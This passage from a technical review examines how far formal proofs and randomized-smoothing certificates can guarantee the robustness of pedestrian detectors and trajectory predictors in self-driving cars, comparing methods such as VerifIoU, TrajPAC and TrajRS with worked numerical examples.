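The network first produces many candidate boxes for the same person. A step called *non-maximum suppression* removes the duplicates. It discards every box with confidence below a threshold. It then keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

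Small shifts in the boxes can change which obstacles this step keeps. Suppose it deletes any box whose IoU with a kept box is above 0.5, and two people of the same size stand almost one behind the other. If their boxes are offset by 11 pixels, the IoU is 0.46 and both people stay on the list. If the offset is 9 pixels, the IoU is 0.54 and the step deletes one person's box.

For a classifier, the verifier only has to show that the correct label's score stays above each of the others, which is a set of linear comparisons. IoU is nonlinear because it is a ratio of products of the network's outputs, and suppression adds an either/or decision for every pair of boxes that might overlap. The final list of boxes also has no fixed length or order, so it isn't obvious which box in one image corresponds to which box in a slightly altered one.

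### A small YOLO network

The cut-down detector that the α,β-CROWN team supplied to the competition avoids most of these difficulties. It is based on YOLOv2, an early member of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. If a camera image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels were shrunk to that size, the pedestrian at 20 m would be about four pixels tall. The network divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and outputs five candidate boxes for each, or 845 in all.

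The property holds if, for every permitted change to the pixels, at least one candidate still identifies the same object with confidence above a set threshold. Of the 72 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, proved eight. No tool found a counterexample.

These proofs cover only the detector's raw candidate boxes, before suppression. The network could satisfy the property and the car could still fail to detect a pedestrian, because suppression might delete the pedestrian's box and keep the box of someone standing next to them. The property also allows boxes around people who aren't there, and the published description sets no limit on how far the successful box may move.

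### Proving where something is

To prove something about a position, a verifier must bound a network's numerical outputs, but many verifiers were built to check labels. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues ran into this problem in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024). They trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a LEGO road in images from a small robot car. The network doesn't detect obstacles, but like a detector it outputs a position. They wanted to prove that slight changes to an image move this position only slightly. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another with an extra penalty for breaking this requirement.

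They could not prove it for either version. They tried four verifiers through a framework that runs several. Two didn't support the network's operations, one stopped with an error and the last returned "unknown". They found that α,β-CROWN would have needed modification because it required a classifier. NNV did produce bounds. When each pixel of the normalised input image could change by up to 0.001, the bounds on the centre's horizontal position ran from 9 to 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. At 0.01, they covered the whole image. The penalty in training didn't make the bounds tighter.

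The wide bounds may mean that the network is sensitive to small changes, as Bukhari and colleagues infer, or only that the verifier's estimate is loose. The result therefore doesn't show how much the output actually changes.

The choice of bound also makes a large difference for IoU. If a verifier has shown that each edge of a pedestrian's detected box is within 3 pixels of the true edge, and the true box is 30 by 85 pixels, then the detected box is between 24 by 79 and 36 by 91 pixels. Plain interval arithmetic divides the smallest possible overlap, 24 × 79 = 1,896 pixels, by the largest possible union, which it calculates as 2,550 + 3,276 − 1,896 = 3,930 pixels. The result is 0.48, so the proof fails at the threshold of 0.5. This bound is too low because it combines the overlap of the smallest box with the area of the largest, and no single box can have both.

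*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) removes this looseness with a method called IBP IoU, or VerifIoU. The paper shows that IoU never falls when one edge moves closer to the true edge, wherever the other three are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, and with four edges there are only 16 such boxes to check. In the example, the worst box is the smallest, with an IoU of 1,896 / 2,550 = 0.74, so the property holds.

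They tested the method on a small network that locates a runway in aerial images of 256 by 256 pixels. With 40 images and noise of up to 0.0004 per pixel value, it certified 97.2% of the boxes, while plain interval arithmetic on the same network bounds certified 25.0%. With noise of up to 0.0008, the method certified 27.8% and interval arithmetic certified none. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one colour step out of 255, which is too small to appear in an ordinary stored image.

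The runway network outputs exactly one box, so it has no duplicates to remove. Cohen and colleagues leave YOLO networks and non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, to future work. In one landing sequence, they found that detection was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. The same is likely on a road, because a person 200 m from the car is only about three pixels wide, and a sideways error of one pixel lowers the IoU to 0.5.

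### Checking several outputs together

The car often relies on a combination of outputs. Suppose it estimates distance from the height of the pedestrian's box. For the estimate to be right within 1 m at 20 m, the height must be between 81 and 89 pixels. If we verify the top and bottom edges separately, we have to limit each to an error of 2 pixels, because the errors might go in opposite directions. A box shifted up by 3 pixels would break these limits, although its height, and so the estimated distance, would be exactly right.

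Luo and Liu developed a joint check for keypoint detection, in which a network marks particular points on an object (*From Decoupled to Coupled*, 2026). Their network marks 23 points on a parked airplane, and a separate program uses them to calculate the airplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. For each point, it outputs a map of scores over the image, and the highest score is at the point's predicted location.

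Their verifier first computes a set that contains every score map the permitted images can produce. A mixed-integer solver then searches this set for maps whose highest scores put the points outside the joint limits. If the solver shows that there are none, the property is proved. They allowed errors of 5° in orientation and of 2 to 10 m in position, depending on the direction, and considered images in which an object such as a person or vehicle appears beside the airplane. The joint check proved the property for 196 of 198 images, while an earlier method that checked each point separately proved it for none.

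The joint check also became much weaker when the allowed errors were cut to a fifth. It proved the property for only 10 of 97 images, although random sampling found no violation in 86 of the 97. The total fell from 198 images to 97 because it included only those on which the unaltered result was accurate enough, so a high share of proofs doesn't mean that the network is usually right.

### Certifying a whole detector by sampling

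*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) came before all of these proofs and covers full-size detectors, including suppression. Its method treats the detector as a black box and runs it on many copies of an image with random noise added. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which usually averages a network's outputs or takes a vote. Averaging works badly for boxes. If the detector places the left edge at pixel 100 in most copies and at pixel 600 in a few, the average falls between the two, where there may be no object. The method takes the median instead, which a few extreme values barely affect.

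The median also comes with a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise, and ε the largest permitted change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values. Then the median for any image within ε lies between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

p_low = Φ(−ε/σ) and p_high = Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. So if the 31st percentile of the left edge is 99 and the 69th is 103, no permitted change can move the median left edge outside the range from 99 to 103. The percentiles come from a finite sample, so in practice the bounds are slightly wider and hold with a chosen confidence.

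Applying this requires matching the boxes in one noisy copy to those in another. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or confidence, group them by class or by region of the image, and fill gaps in the lists with infinite values. If a pedestrian is missing from too many copies, the upper percentile is infinite and her box gets no certificate. Otherwise, the guaranteed overlap is the lowest IoU among the 16 extreme boxes.

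The method was applied to three full-size detectors, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, without retraining them. The illustrations use ε = 0.36. A change of this size, spread evenly over an image of 640 by 480 pixels with values from 0 to 1, would alter each value by about a tenth of a colour step. Concentrated on a single value, it would be 92 steps.

The guarantee applies only to the median, so the car would have to use the median's boxes while driving. With 1,000 noisy copies of each image and ten images a second, the detector would have to run 10,000 times a second for each camera. Sampling has since spread to other tasks. The verifier NNV, for example, now uses conformal prediction, which sets a margin from observed errors, for networks too large for its exact methods.

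The formal work on lidar that Luo and Liu review covers much less. Several studies verify systems whose networks process lidar readings directly, but these networks have only a few hidden layers. Other methods bound the error in an object's position once a network has found the object's keypoints in a lidar-style point cloud. Neither kind of work proves anything about a network that lists all the road users in a scan.

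### From pixel noise to fog and glare

Most of these guarantees concern changes too small for a person to notice, but on the road the large changes are the dangerous ones. A standard model of fog blends each pixel with the colour of the fog, and the fog's share grows with distance. If visibility is 100 m, fog contributes about 45% of the light that reaches the camera from the direction of a pedestrian 20 m away. If the fog has a brightness of 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, the brightness of her dark coat rises from 60 to about 123. This is a change of about 63 steps, while the runway proofs cover noise of a fraction of one step.

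Raising the noise limit to 63 steps wouldn't help. If the road behind her has a brightness of 120, the permitted images would include one in which her coat and the road are exactly the same colour. No detector could find her in that image, so the property would be false for every detector.

Fog changes the pixels together, in a pattern that depends mainly on its density and on the distance of each object. A specification can therefore describe fog by letting only one or two numbers vary. It can describe changes in overall brightness and contrast the same way. Cohen and colleagues certified 66.7% of the runway network's boxes under a brightness shift of up to 0.008, but only 27.8% under independent pixel noise a tenth as large.

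Researchers have written such specifications for several kinds of change. The table gives the largest number of proofs by any one verifier for each.

| Change | Extent | Network's task | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moves or turns (Ladner and colleagues) | About 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | Name an indoor object | 93 of 100 |
| Handwritten digit slants (Ladner and colleagues) | Range drawn by a trained image generator | Read the digit | 64 of 72 |
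| Image gets brighter (Cohen and colleagues) | Up to about 2 colour steps | Locate a runway | 66.7% of boxes |
| One object partly covers an airplane (Luo and Liu) | One fixed position | Mark 23 points on it | 187 of 196 |
| Any of four objects partly covers it (Luo and Liu) | Four fixed positions | Mark 23 points on it | 65 of 126 |

These changes sound more like real driving conditions than pixel noise does, but they are often tiny. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves only 0.01 mm in a millionth of a second. The camera problems also include images that real movement would not produce, because they let each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values recorded for it during the movement.

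The proofs about an object in front of the airplane have a different gap. Luo and Liu take the original image and one or more versions with an object pasted in, and their proof covers all blends of these images. Blending the original with a version that shows a person in front of the wing produces a partly transparent person in the same place. These blends generally don't include the same person one pixel further to the left. To cover a person walking across the image, engineers would need many such sets of blends, or a generator that can draw the person at every position.

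If glare from a low sun drives every pixel around the pedestrian to 255, the image contains no information about her, so no training can make a detector robust to such glare. Engineers can instead require the system to recognise when part of the image is unusable, and the car to slow down or rely on another sensor.

### Objects outside the labelled data

All these proofs start from an image whose correct answer is already known. To check that a predicted box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5, the verifier needs the true box, which a person or a simulator has to supply. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that verification is usually limited to the neighbourhood of available data and gives no real guarantee for unseen data.

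More proofs of the same kind don't close this gap. Suppose engineers prove a detector robust around 100,000 images of pedestrians, none of whom uses a wheelchair. The camera's image of the first wheelchair user the car meets will differ from all of those images by far more than a few colour steps, so no proof applies to it. The detector may still find her, but only testing can give evidence of this, and only if someone thought to include wheelchair users in the tests. Uber's software never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, and proofs around correctly labelled images of pedestrians and cyclists would not have revealed this weakness.

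### Errors that change what the car does

Nobody can guarantee that a detector finds everything, so it matters which errors affect the car's behaviour. Missing a pedestrian 15 m ahead can be fatal, while missing one 150 m away on a side street usually has no effect, but the standard scores for detectors count each as one missed object. Several research groups have therefore proposed measures that compare the planner's decisions with and without the error.

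Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the idea while the car is driving. Running a detector on every pixel of a high-resolution image takes a lot of computation, but the detector misses small objects at low resolution. Their system runs a detector at low resolution and lets the planner choose an action. It then inserts an imaginary object at many positions, one at a time, and records where the object would change that action. It examines those parts of the image at high resolution, along with the detections that led to the action, and repeats until the action no longer changes.

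A car that is travelling at 10 m/s and needs 0.5 s to react must brake at 10² / (2(d − 5)) m/s² to stop before an obstacle d metres away. If the planner brakes gently when this value reaches 2 m/s² and hard when it reaches 4 m/s², failing to detect a pedestrian in the car's path can change the planner's action only if she is within 30 m. If the car is already braking gently, she must be within 17.5 m, and if it is already braking hard, missing her cannot change the action.

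On three collections of driving data, the system chose the same action as a detector run on the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the two actions are identical under three conditions. The planner must be of a suitable type, such as one that brakes for the most urgent object and ignores the rest. The detector must give the same results on a part of the image as on the whole, and the examined parts must contain every object that matters. Real images meet the last two conditions only approximately, and the system doesn't check them while the car is driving. At ten frames a second, the actions would differ in about 470 to 900 frames an hour.

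The theorem compares the system with the high-resolution detector rather than with the true scene, so if that detector also misses the pedestrian, the system reproduces the mistake. The ranking of errors also depends on the planner correctly identifying what matters. When Uber's software classed the woman in Tempe as a vehicle in the next lane, it predicted that she would stay there. Adding an imaginary vehicle to that lane would not have changed the car's action, so this test would have marked the lane as unimportant while she was crossing it.

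It is safer to judge a detection error by where the road user could physically go than by where the planner expects them to go. The pedestrian at the kerb could step into the car's path before the car reached her, so an error that hides her matters even if the planner assumes she will wait.

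## Can a trajectory predictor be certified against errors in its input?

A trajectory predictor takes positions rather than images as input, so an error in a detected box or a distance estimate gives it a slightly wrong history. In most of the research, a history is a person's last eight or nine positions, 0.4 s apart, and the predictor outputs the next twelve, which cover 4.8 s. Eight positions are only 16 numbers, each with a physical meaning, so it is much easier to specify which input errors a predictor should tolerate than it is for a network that takes camera images.

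### How small errors grow

The simplest predictor assumes that people keep their current speed and direction. Suppose it calculates the pedestrian's speed from her last two positions, recorded 0.4 s apart. If the tracker places the last one 3 cm too close to the road and the one before it 3 cm too far away, the speed is wrong by 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15 m/s. The position predicted for 4.8 s later is then wrong by 0.03 + 0.15 × 4.8 = 0.75 m. A neural network applies a more complicated rule, but it has to infer her speed and direction from the same positions, so it can magnify errors in the same way.

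Researchers search for the most damaging errors with *adversarial attacks*. Like a verifier searching for counterexamples, the usual attack changes the past coordinates in small steps that increase the prediction error, while keeping each coordinate within the permitted range. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the first such analysis of predictors, concluded that they are generally vulnerable and that an attack can make a self-driving car brake hard. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) added a model of vehicle motion to the search, so that a real vehicle could drive the altered history. This attack raised the prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation it made the self-driving car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

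Some predictors do far worse. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked two predictors on recordings of German roundabouts. The average displacement error (ADE) of Trajectron++ rose from 0.12 m on the original histories to 4.99 m after an attack limited to changes of 0.25 m. ADAPT was much less accurate on the original histories, with an ADE of 0.54 m, but the attack raised its error only to 0.66 m.

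A real attacker would need the network's parameters and would have to drive the altered path precisely. A tracker's accidental errors are unlikely to be the worst possible ones, but they could be, and an attack shows how much damage they could then do.

One defence is to train the predictor on past trajectories altered by attacks. Cao, Xu and colleagues did this in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), improving performance under attack by 46% but reducing it by 3% on clean data. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers on evaluating or improving robustness, most of which train or test on altered data. Training on altered data may fail to protect against a stronger attack than the designers tried, whereas a certificate has to cover every change within a stated limit.

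### Two definitions of robustness

A classifier is locally robust if its label stays the same when its input changes slightly. A predicted path always moves a little when its input moves, so a definition of robustness for trajectory predictors has to limit that movement and specify what it is measured from. *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed two definitions. Both consider every history in which each coordinate, for the person whose path is being predicted and for everyone nearby, differs from the recorded one by at most r.

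*Label robustness* requires every prediction Y that the network can make from such a history to stay within a chosen threshold s of the path the person really took, so that ADE(Y, Y_true) ≤ s. *Pure robustness* requires each Y to stay within s of at least one prediction Ŷ that the network makes from the recorded history, so that ADE(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s. One such Ŷ is enough because many predictors are partly random and output different paths each time they run on the same history.

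Pure robustness can be checked without the true future, but it favours predictors that respond slowly. The TrajPAC experiments use r = 0.03 m and s = 0.5 m. With these values, a predictor that uses only the last two positions is not purely robust, because errors of 3 cm in both directions on the ground can shift its path by 0.59 m on average. A predictor that calculates speed from the first and last of the eight positions shifts by only 0.12 m, well within the limit. If a pedestrian stands still for seven positions and steps forward 0.56 m before the eighth, the first predictor correctly estimates her speed as 1.4 m/s. The second estimates 0.2 m/s and predicts that she will move less than a metre in the next 4.8 s.

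The definition has another weakness for multimodal predictors. Suppose the original output contains a waiting path and a crossing path, and a small change to the history removes the crossing path. The predictor still counts as robust because every remaining prediction resembles an original one, but a planner might now drive on. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers a stricter comparison with an original prediction drawn at random, which would reveal the loss if the crossing path had been likely enough.

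### Fitting a linear model to the predictor

TrajPAC treats the predictor as a black box and gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. It first draws many altered histories at random from the permitted range, runs the predictor on each, and records the ADE between the resulting prediction and either the true path or a prediction made from the original history.

It then fits a linear function to these errors, with one coefficient for every coordinate of every history, plus a constant. A linear programme chooses the coefficients and constant to minimise the margin λ, which is the largest gap between the function and any recorded error.

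The last step is to find the function's maximum over the permitted range. Because the function is linear, it is largest when each coordinate is at the end of its range that raises the value. Suppose the function gives an ADE of 0.6 m for the recorded history, the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 6, and the margin λ is 0.1 m. The maximum including the margin is then 0.6 + 0.03 × 6 + 0.1 = 0.88 m. If the threshold is 1 m, TrajPAC answers "yes". If the maximum exceeds the threshold, TrajPAC looks for a real violation among its samples and at the history where the function is largest. It answers "no" if it finds one and "unknown" if it doesn't.

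The guarantee depends on the number of samples K:

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1),

where T is the number of past positions, N the number of neighbours, ε the error rate and η the significance level. For eight positions, five neighbours and ε = η = 0.01, this gives 200 × (4.6 + 96 + 1), or about 20,300 samples. TrajPAC can then state, with 99% confidence, that the error stays within the margin for at least 99% of random draws from the permitted range.

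A "yes" allows exceptions for up to 1% of random draws, so it is weaker than label robustness, which allows none. For the predictor that uses the last two positions, the error is close to its worst only if four coordinates are all near their limits in the right direction. If "near" means the outermost tenth of the range, this happens in one random draw in 10,000, well within the 1%. The linear function partly makes up for this, because its maximum includes corners that random draws almost never reach, but only to the extent that the predictor behaves linearly there. Lowering the error rate to one in a million would take about 203 million samples.

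### What TrajPAC found

Zhang and colleagues picked three trajectories at random from each of the five scenes of ETH/UCY, a standard collection of recorded pedestrian movements, and tested four predictors (Trajectron++, MemoNet, AgentFormer and MID) on them. Each coordinate could change by up to 0.03 m. The threshold was 1 m for label robustness and 0.5 m for pure robustness. They let each predictor output 20 paths and scored only the best one, so a predictor passed the label test if any of them was close enough to the true path.

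TrajPAC found real violations of label robustness in 27 of the 60 cases, 13 of them for AgentFormer and only two for MemoNet. It found violations of pure robustness in five cases, all of which had also failed the label test. In most of the other 22 label failures, the main problem was probably that the predictions were already far from the path the person took, rather than that they moved.

To check TrajPAC's answers, the researchers attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. The attacks found no violations in the cases where TrajPAC had answered "yes", and they missed some violations that TrajPAC found. A stronger attack might still succeed where these failed, but the results are consistent with the guarantee.

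The verdicts depend strongly on the radius. For one history, TrajPAC's upper bound on MemoNet's error was 0.98 m at a radius of 0.03 m, which just passes. The bound rose to 1.12 m at a radius of 0.05 m and 1.49 m at 0.1 m. One of the altered histories sampled at 0.1 m gave an actual error of 1.14 m, so the violation at that radius was real. In the first section's example, the detector's position for the pedestrian was already off by 0.1 m in each direction.

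The linear function also shows which inputs matter most. Recent positions usually had larger coefficients than older ones, as in the simple predictor, and the person's own history usually mattered more than the neighbours'.

Zhang and colleagues call TrajPAC highly efficient because fitting and checking take about a second, but that time excludes sampling. Trajectron++ runs about 52 times a second, so 20,300 samples take six and a half minutes. MID, a diffusion model that produces a path by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps, takes about 20 hours to produce 10,000 samples. To save time, the researchers took only 7,000 samples from MID, using 4,000 to find the most influential coordinates and 3,000 to fit a function of those alone. By their formula, 3,000 samples are enough for only about nine coefficients. Each run checks one person in one scene, so TrajPAC can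 test a predictor before release but is too slow to run in a moving car.

### Why smoothing gives a radius

Randomized smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues used for detectors, certifies a new predictor that runs the original one on many noisy copies of the history and combines the results. Deriving the certificate requires only the network's outputs.

A prediction is acceptable if it meets some condition, for example an ADE below 2 m. Let p be the probability that the prediction is acceptable when we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the history. Suppose an error changes the history by δ, whose size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. We want to know how much the error can lower p.

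The histories that lead to acceptable predictions form a set A, whose shape we don't know. All we know is that the noisy copies land in it with probability p. Shifting the history by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which makes points on one side more likely and points on the other side less likely. How much a point's probability changes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible A therefore lies entirely on the side that the cloud moves away from, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For A to have probability p, the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original centre, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. After the shift, it is only Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations from the new centre. For every possible A, the new probability p′ therefore satisfies

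p′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is at least one half as long as ‖δ‖ ≤ R, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.3 m and 90% of the noisy copies give an acceptable prediction, the certified radius is 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38 m. For any input error up to that size, most noisy copies still give an acceptable prediction. The same argument, applied to the condition "the predicted coordinate is at most c", gives the percentile bounds on the median that Chiang and colleagues used for bounding boxes.

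### Boxes around the predicted path

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applies those percentile bounds to pedestrian paths. The method runs a predictor on 100 noisy copies of a pedestrian's past positions and takes the median of each predicted coordinate as the smoothed prediction. The percentiles set the edges of a box around each predicted position. If the past positions change by no more than R = 0.1 m in total, the smoothed prediction stays inside the boxes.

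Raising the noise level σ from 0.08 m to 0.4 m changes the box's range from the 11th–89th percentiles of the 100 outputs to the 40th–60th. The box can then be narrower, but the noise hides more of the person's real movement and the prediction gets worse. Bahari and colleagues therefore pass each noisy copy through a filter before the predictor receives it. For the predictor EqMotion, with the noise set so that the final displacement error (FDE) was 1.2 m, the filter reduced the final box's half-diagonal from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. They also tried the mean instead of the median. The mean requires limits on the outputs, which they took from the training data, and the boxes came out considerably larger.

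They tested three predictors on Trajnet++, a benchmark of pedestrian recordings. The certified FDE is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the final box. The certified collision rate is the share of scenes in which at least one neighbour's recorded position falls inside the boxes.

| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Certified FDE | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
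|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing increased EqMotion's error by only 2 cm, but the largest error that the method could not rule out was nearly twice the ordinary error. The 57% is the share of scenes in which the boxes are large enough to contain another person, not the share of predictions that would lead to a crash. Because the boxes are this large, a planner that kept clear of them would often find no way through a crowd.

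These boxes account for errors in only one person's history. Adding noise to everyone's history increased the half-diagonal from 0.99 m to 1.21 m at the same FDE. The smoothed predictor took less than 0.1 s per prediction on a single graphics card, so a car could compute the boxes while driving.

The certified worst case does not seem far above the real one. According to the supplement to the 2025 version of *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, an attack that changed the input by a total of 0.1 m raised the original EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 m on part of the benchmark. The certified FDE of the smoothed version was 1.87 m. The two figures are for different predictors, and a stronger attack might raise the original's FDE above 1.73 m. If the percentiles are exact, no permitted attack can raise the smoothed version's FDE above 1.87 m.

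### A radius for each scene

Bahari and colleagues fix the size of the input error and calculate how far the prediction can move. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) fixes the acceptable prediction error s and calculates the radius R, using either of two criteria. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" accepts a noisy copy of the input if the best of 20 predicted paths has an ADE of at most s. "Robustness for all possible predictions" accepts it only if every path does.

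To estimate p for the second definition, they draw 1,000 noisy copies of a history and 1,000 predictions for each, so one certificate takes a million predictions. In practice "all" means at least 99%, and a noisy copy is acceptable if at most one of its 1,000 predictions misses the threshold. They then replace p with a lower bound that holds with high confidence. The table gives the certified radii for one scene outside a hotel, with σ = 0.3 m.

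| Smoothed predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

We can learn little about Trajectron++ and MID from their identical values, because the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies are acceptable, p might be slightly below 1. At the paper's significance level of 0.001, split evenly between an upper and a lower bound, the lower bound on p is 0.0005^(1/1000) = 0.9924. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9924) is 2.43, the radius can't exceed 0.3 × 2.43 = 0.73 m. With 10,000 copies, the same two predictors could have reached 0.95 m. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, which measures positions in pixels, σ was 3, and MID's radius levels off at 7.29 pixels for the same reason.

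The thresholds are also generous. Suppose the pedestrian in the running example sets off at 1.4 m/s, but the predicted path has her setting off 1.5 s later. The ADE over 4.8 s is 1.86 m, so the prediction counts as acceptable at s = 2 m. But on the predicted path she enters the car's path after 2.6 s, when the car would already have passed, so the car might not brake and would then hit her. At s = 4 m, even a prediction that she will stand still is acceptable, because its ADE is 3.6 m.

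TrajRS's larger experiment used the optimal prediction, with 500 random samples from each collection, 10,000 noisy copies of each history, and a threshold of 2 m on ETH/UCY. That threshold was roughly seven to ten times the error of the four original predictors, whose best-of-20 ADE on unaltered histories was between 0.21 and 0.29 m. Smoothing slightly improved Trajectron++ and MID at every noise level, but it raised MemoNet's error from 0.21 to 0.59 m at the highest noise level.

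The theorem guarantees that, after a change to the history within the radius, at least half of the noisy copies still lead to acceptable predictions. TrajRS returns a representative path chosen from all the predictions, but it compares that path with the threshold only for the original history. The theorem therefore does not directly limit the returned path's error when the history is altered.

### Does smoothing stop attacks?

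In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing as a defence but computed no certificates. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied it to trajectory prediction, although Bahari and colleagues had done so two years earlier. They averaged 20 noisy runs and compared two kinds of noise. Position noise shifts the past positions directly. Control noise changes the vehicle's past steering and acceleration, and the path is then recalculated, so a vehicle could have driven the noisy history. The table gives the ADE of Trajectron++ on the roundabout data, with the attack limited to 0.25 m.

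| Version of Trajectron++ | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 m | 4.99 m |
| Position noise, σ = 0.25 m | 0.34 m | 1.41 m |
| Control noise, σ = 0.25 m | 0.53 m | 2.82 m |
| Control noise, σ = 1 m | 0.79 m | 10.60 m |
| Control noise in training and use, σ = 0.25 m | 0.38 m | 0.49 m |

Position noise cut the error under attack by more than two thirds but nearly tripled the error without one. For ADAPT, the same noise increased the error both with and without an attack, while control noise reduced it in both cases. The paper concludes that smoothing reduces accuracy on clean data marginally at most, except for Trajectron++ on the roundabouts. Engineers would have to find the right kind and amount of noise for each predictor by experiment, and the wrong choice can double the damage from an attack.

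### Which guarantee is stronger?

The groups that developed these methods criticise one another's guarantees. Bahari and colleagues make three objections to TrajPAC. Its guarantee depends on how the altered histories are distributed, so a guarantee for uniformly random errors may not hold for errors distributed differently. It often needs more than 30,000 samples, while their method needs 100. Its guarantee is also probabilistic, so in their view TrajPAC does not guarantee robustness at all.

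The first objection is the most serious, because nobody has shown that a tracker's errors are uniformly random. A smoothing certificate covers every error within the radius, whatever its distribution. But the third objection also applies to smoothing, because the percentiles come from a finite sample. In their published pseudo-code, Bahari and colleagues take the percentiles directly from the sample, without correcting for sampling error. At σ = 0.16 m, the upper edge of a box is the 73rd percentile. To be 99% sure that the edge is high enough, they would need to take about the 84th of the 100 sorted values, which would make the box larger. TrajRS makes this correction.

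The TrajRS paper objects that TrajPAC checks the original predictor only through a substitute, and so can at best give a lower bound on its radius, while TrajRS computes an exact radius for the smoothed predictor. TrajRS's formula is exact, but it uses a lower bound for p, so the 0.73 m in the table is also a lower bound. TrajPAC also has the advantage that its verdict applies to the predictor engineers trained and tested, while a smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed version.

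Bahari and colleagues' 2024 method is open to the objection that it certifies only the best of several predicted paths, since it keeps only the path closest to the truth for each noisy copy of the input. In the 2025 version, they certify every path and report the one with the lowest certified final displacement error. They assume that each of the predictor's outputs stands for a particular behaviour. If the third output is a crossing path for one noisy copy and a waiting path for the next, the median mixes the two, and the boxes surround a path that nobody would take.

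### Proofs without sampling

None of these works reports an exact proof for a predictor of realistic size. Zhang and colleagues considered it quite difficult to apply solvers or the bounding methods of the second section to the popular predictors, because these are large and their outputs are random. Bahari and colleagues made a similar judgement about common networks in general. In June 2026, the TrajRS paper still compared its guarantees only with those of these two groups' methods, which also rely on samples.

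Predictors should be easier to verify than detectors in one respect, because their inputs are smaller. The histories of six people are 96 numbers, while even the small images in the verification competition have 3,072. But AgentFormer is a transformer, and attention is hard to verify. For MID, a verifier would have to follow the uncertainty through every denoising step. A verifier could treat the random numbers that these predictors draw as additional inputs, but it would then have to prove the property for every possible draw, including ones that almost never occur.

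### From the benchmark to the car

Label robustness, both definitions in TrajRS and the certified FDE all compare predictions with the path the person took. That path isn't available to a car while it is driving, and without it the car can't pick the best of 20 predictions. These certificates can therefore only describe recorded scenes, like the proofs about detectors. Pure robustness and the boxes in the 2025 version of Bahari and colleagues' method don't need the true path, so a car could compute them while driving.

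The permitted errors are also hard to compare because each method measures them differently. The table converts them into an equal shift of every past position. For methods that let neighbours' histories change, the conversion uses five neighbours.

| Method | Permitted change | Equal shift of every position |
|---|---|---|
| TrajPAC | 0.03 m in each coordinate, for everyone | 0.04 m |
| Certified Human Trajectory Prediction | 0.1 m in total, over one person's nine positions | 0.03 m |
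| TrajRS, at its ceiling | 0.73 m in total, over everyone's eight positions | 0.11 m |

TrajRS defines robustness by a radius for each person separately, but its theorem guarantees robustness only if the combined change in all the histories stays within 0.73 m. If six people's histories each changed by 0.73 m, the combined change would be 0.73 × √6 = 1.79 m, which is outside the guarantee. For six people, the theorem supports a radius of at most 0.30 m each.

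Even allowing for shifts of 0.11 m covers only some of the errors that trackers make. A tracker can also confuse two people who pass close to each other and give one the other's past, which changes several positions by half a metre or more. In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's history every time it changed her class, and no certified radius covers the loss of the whole input.

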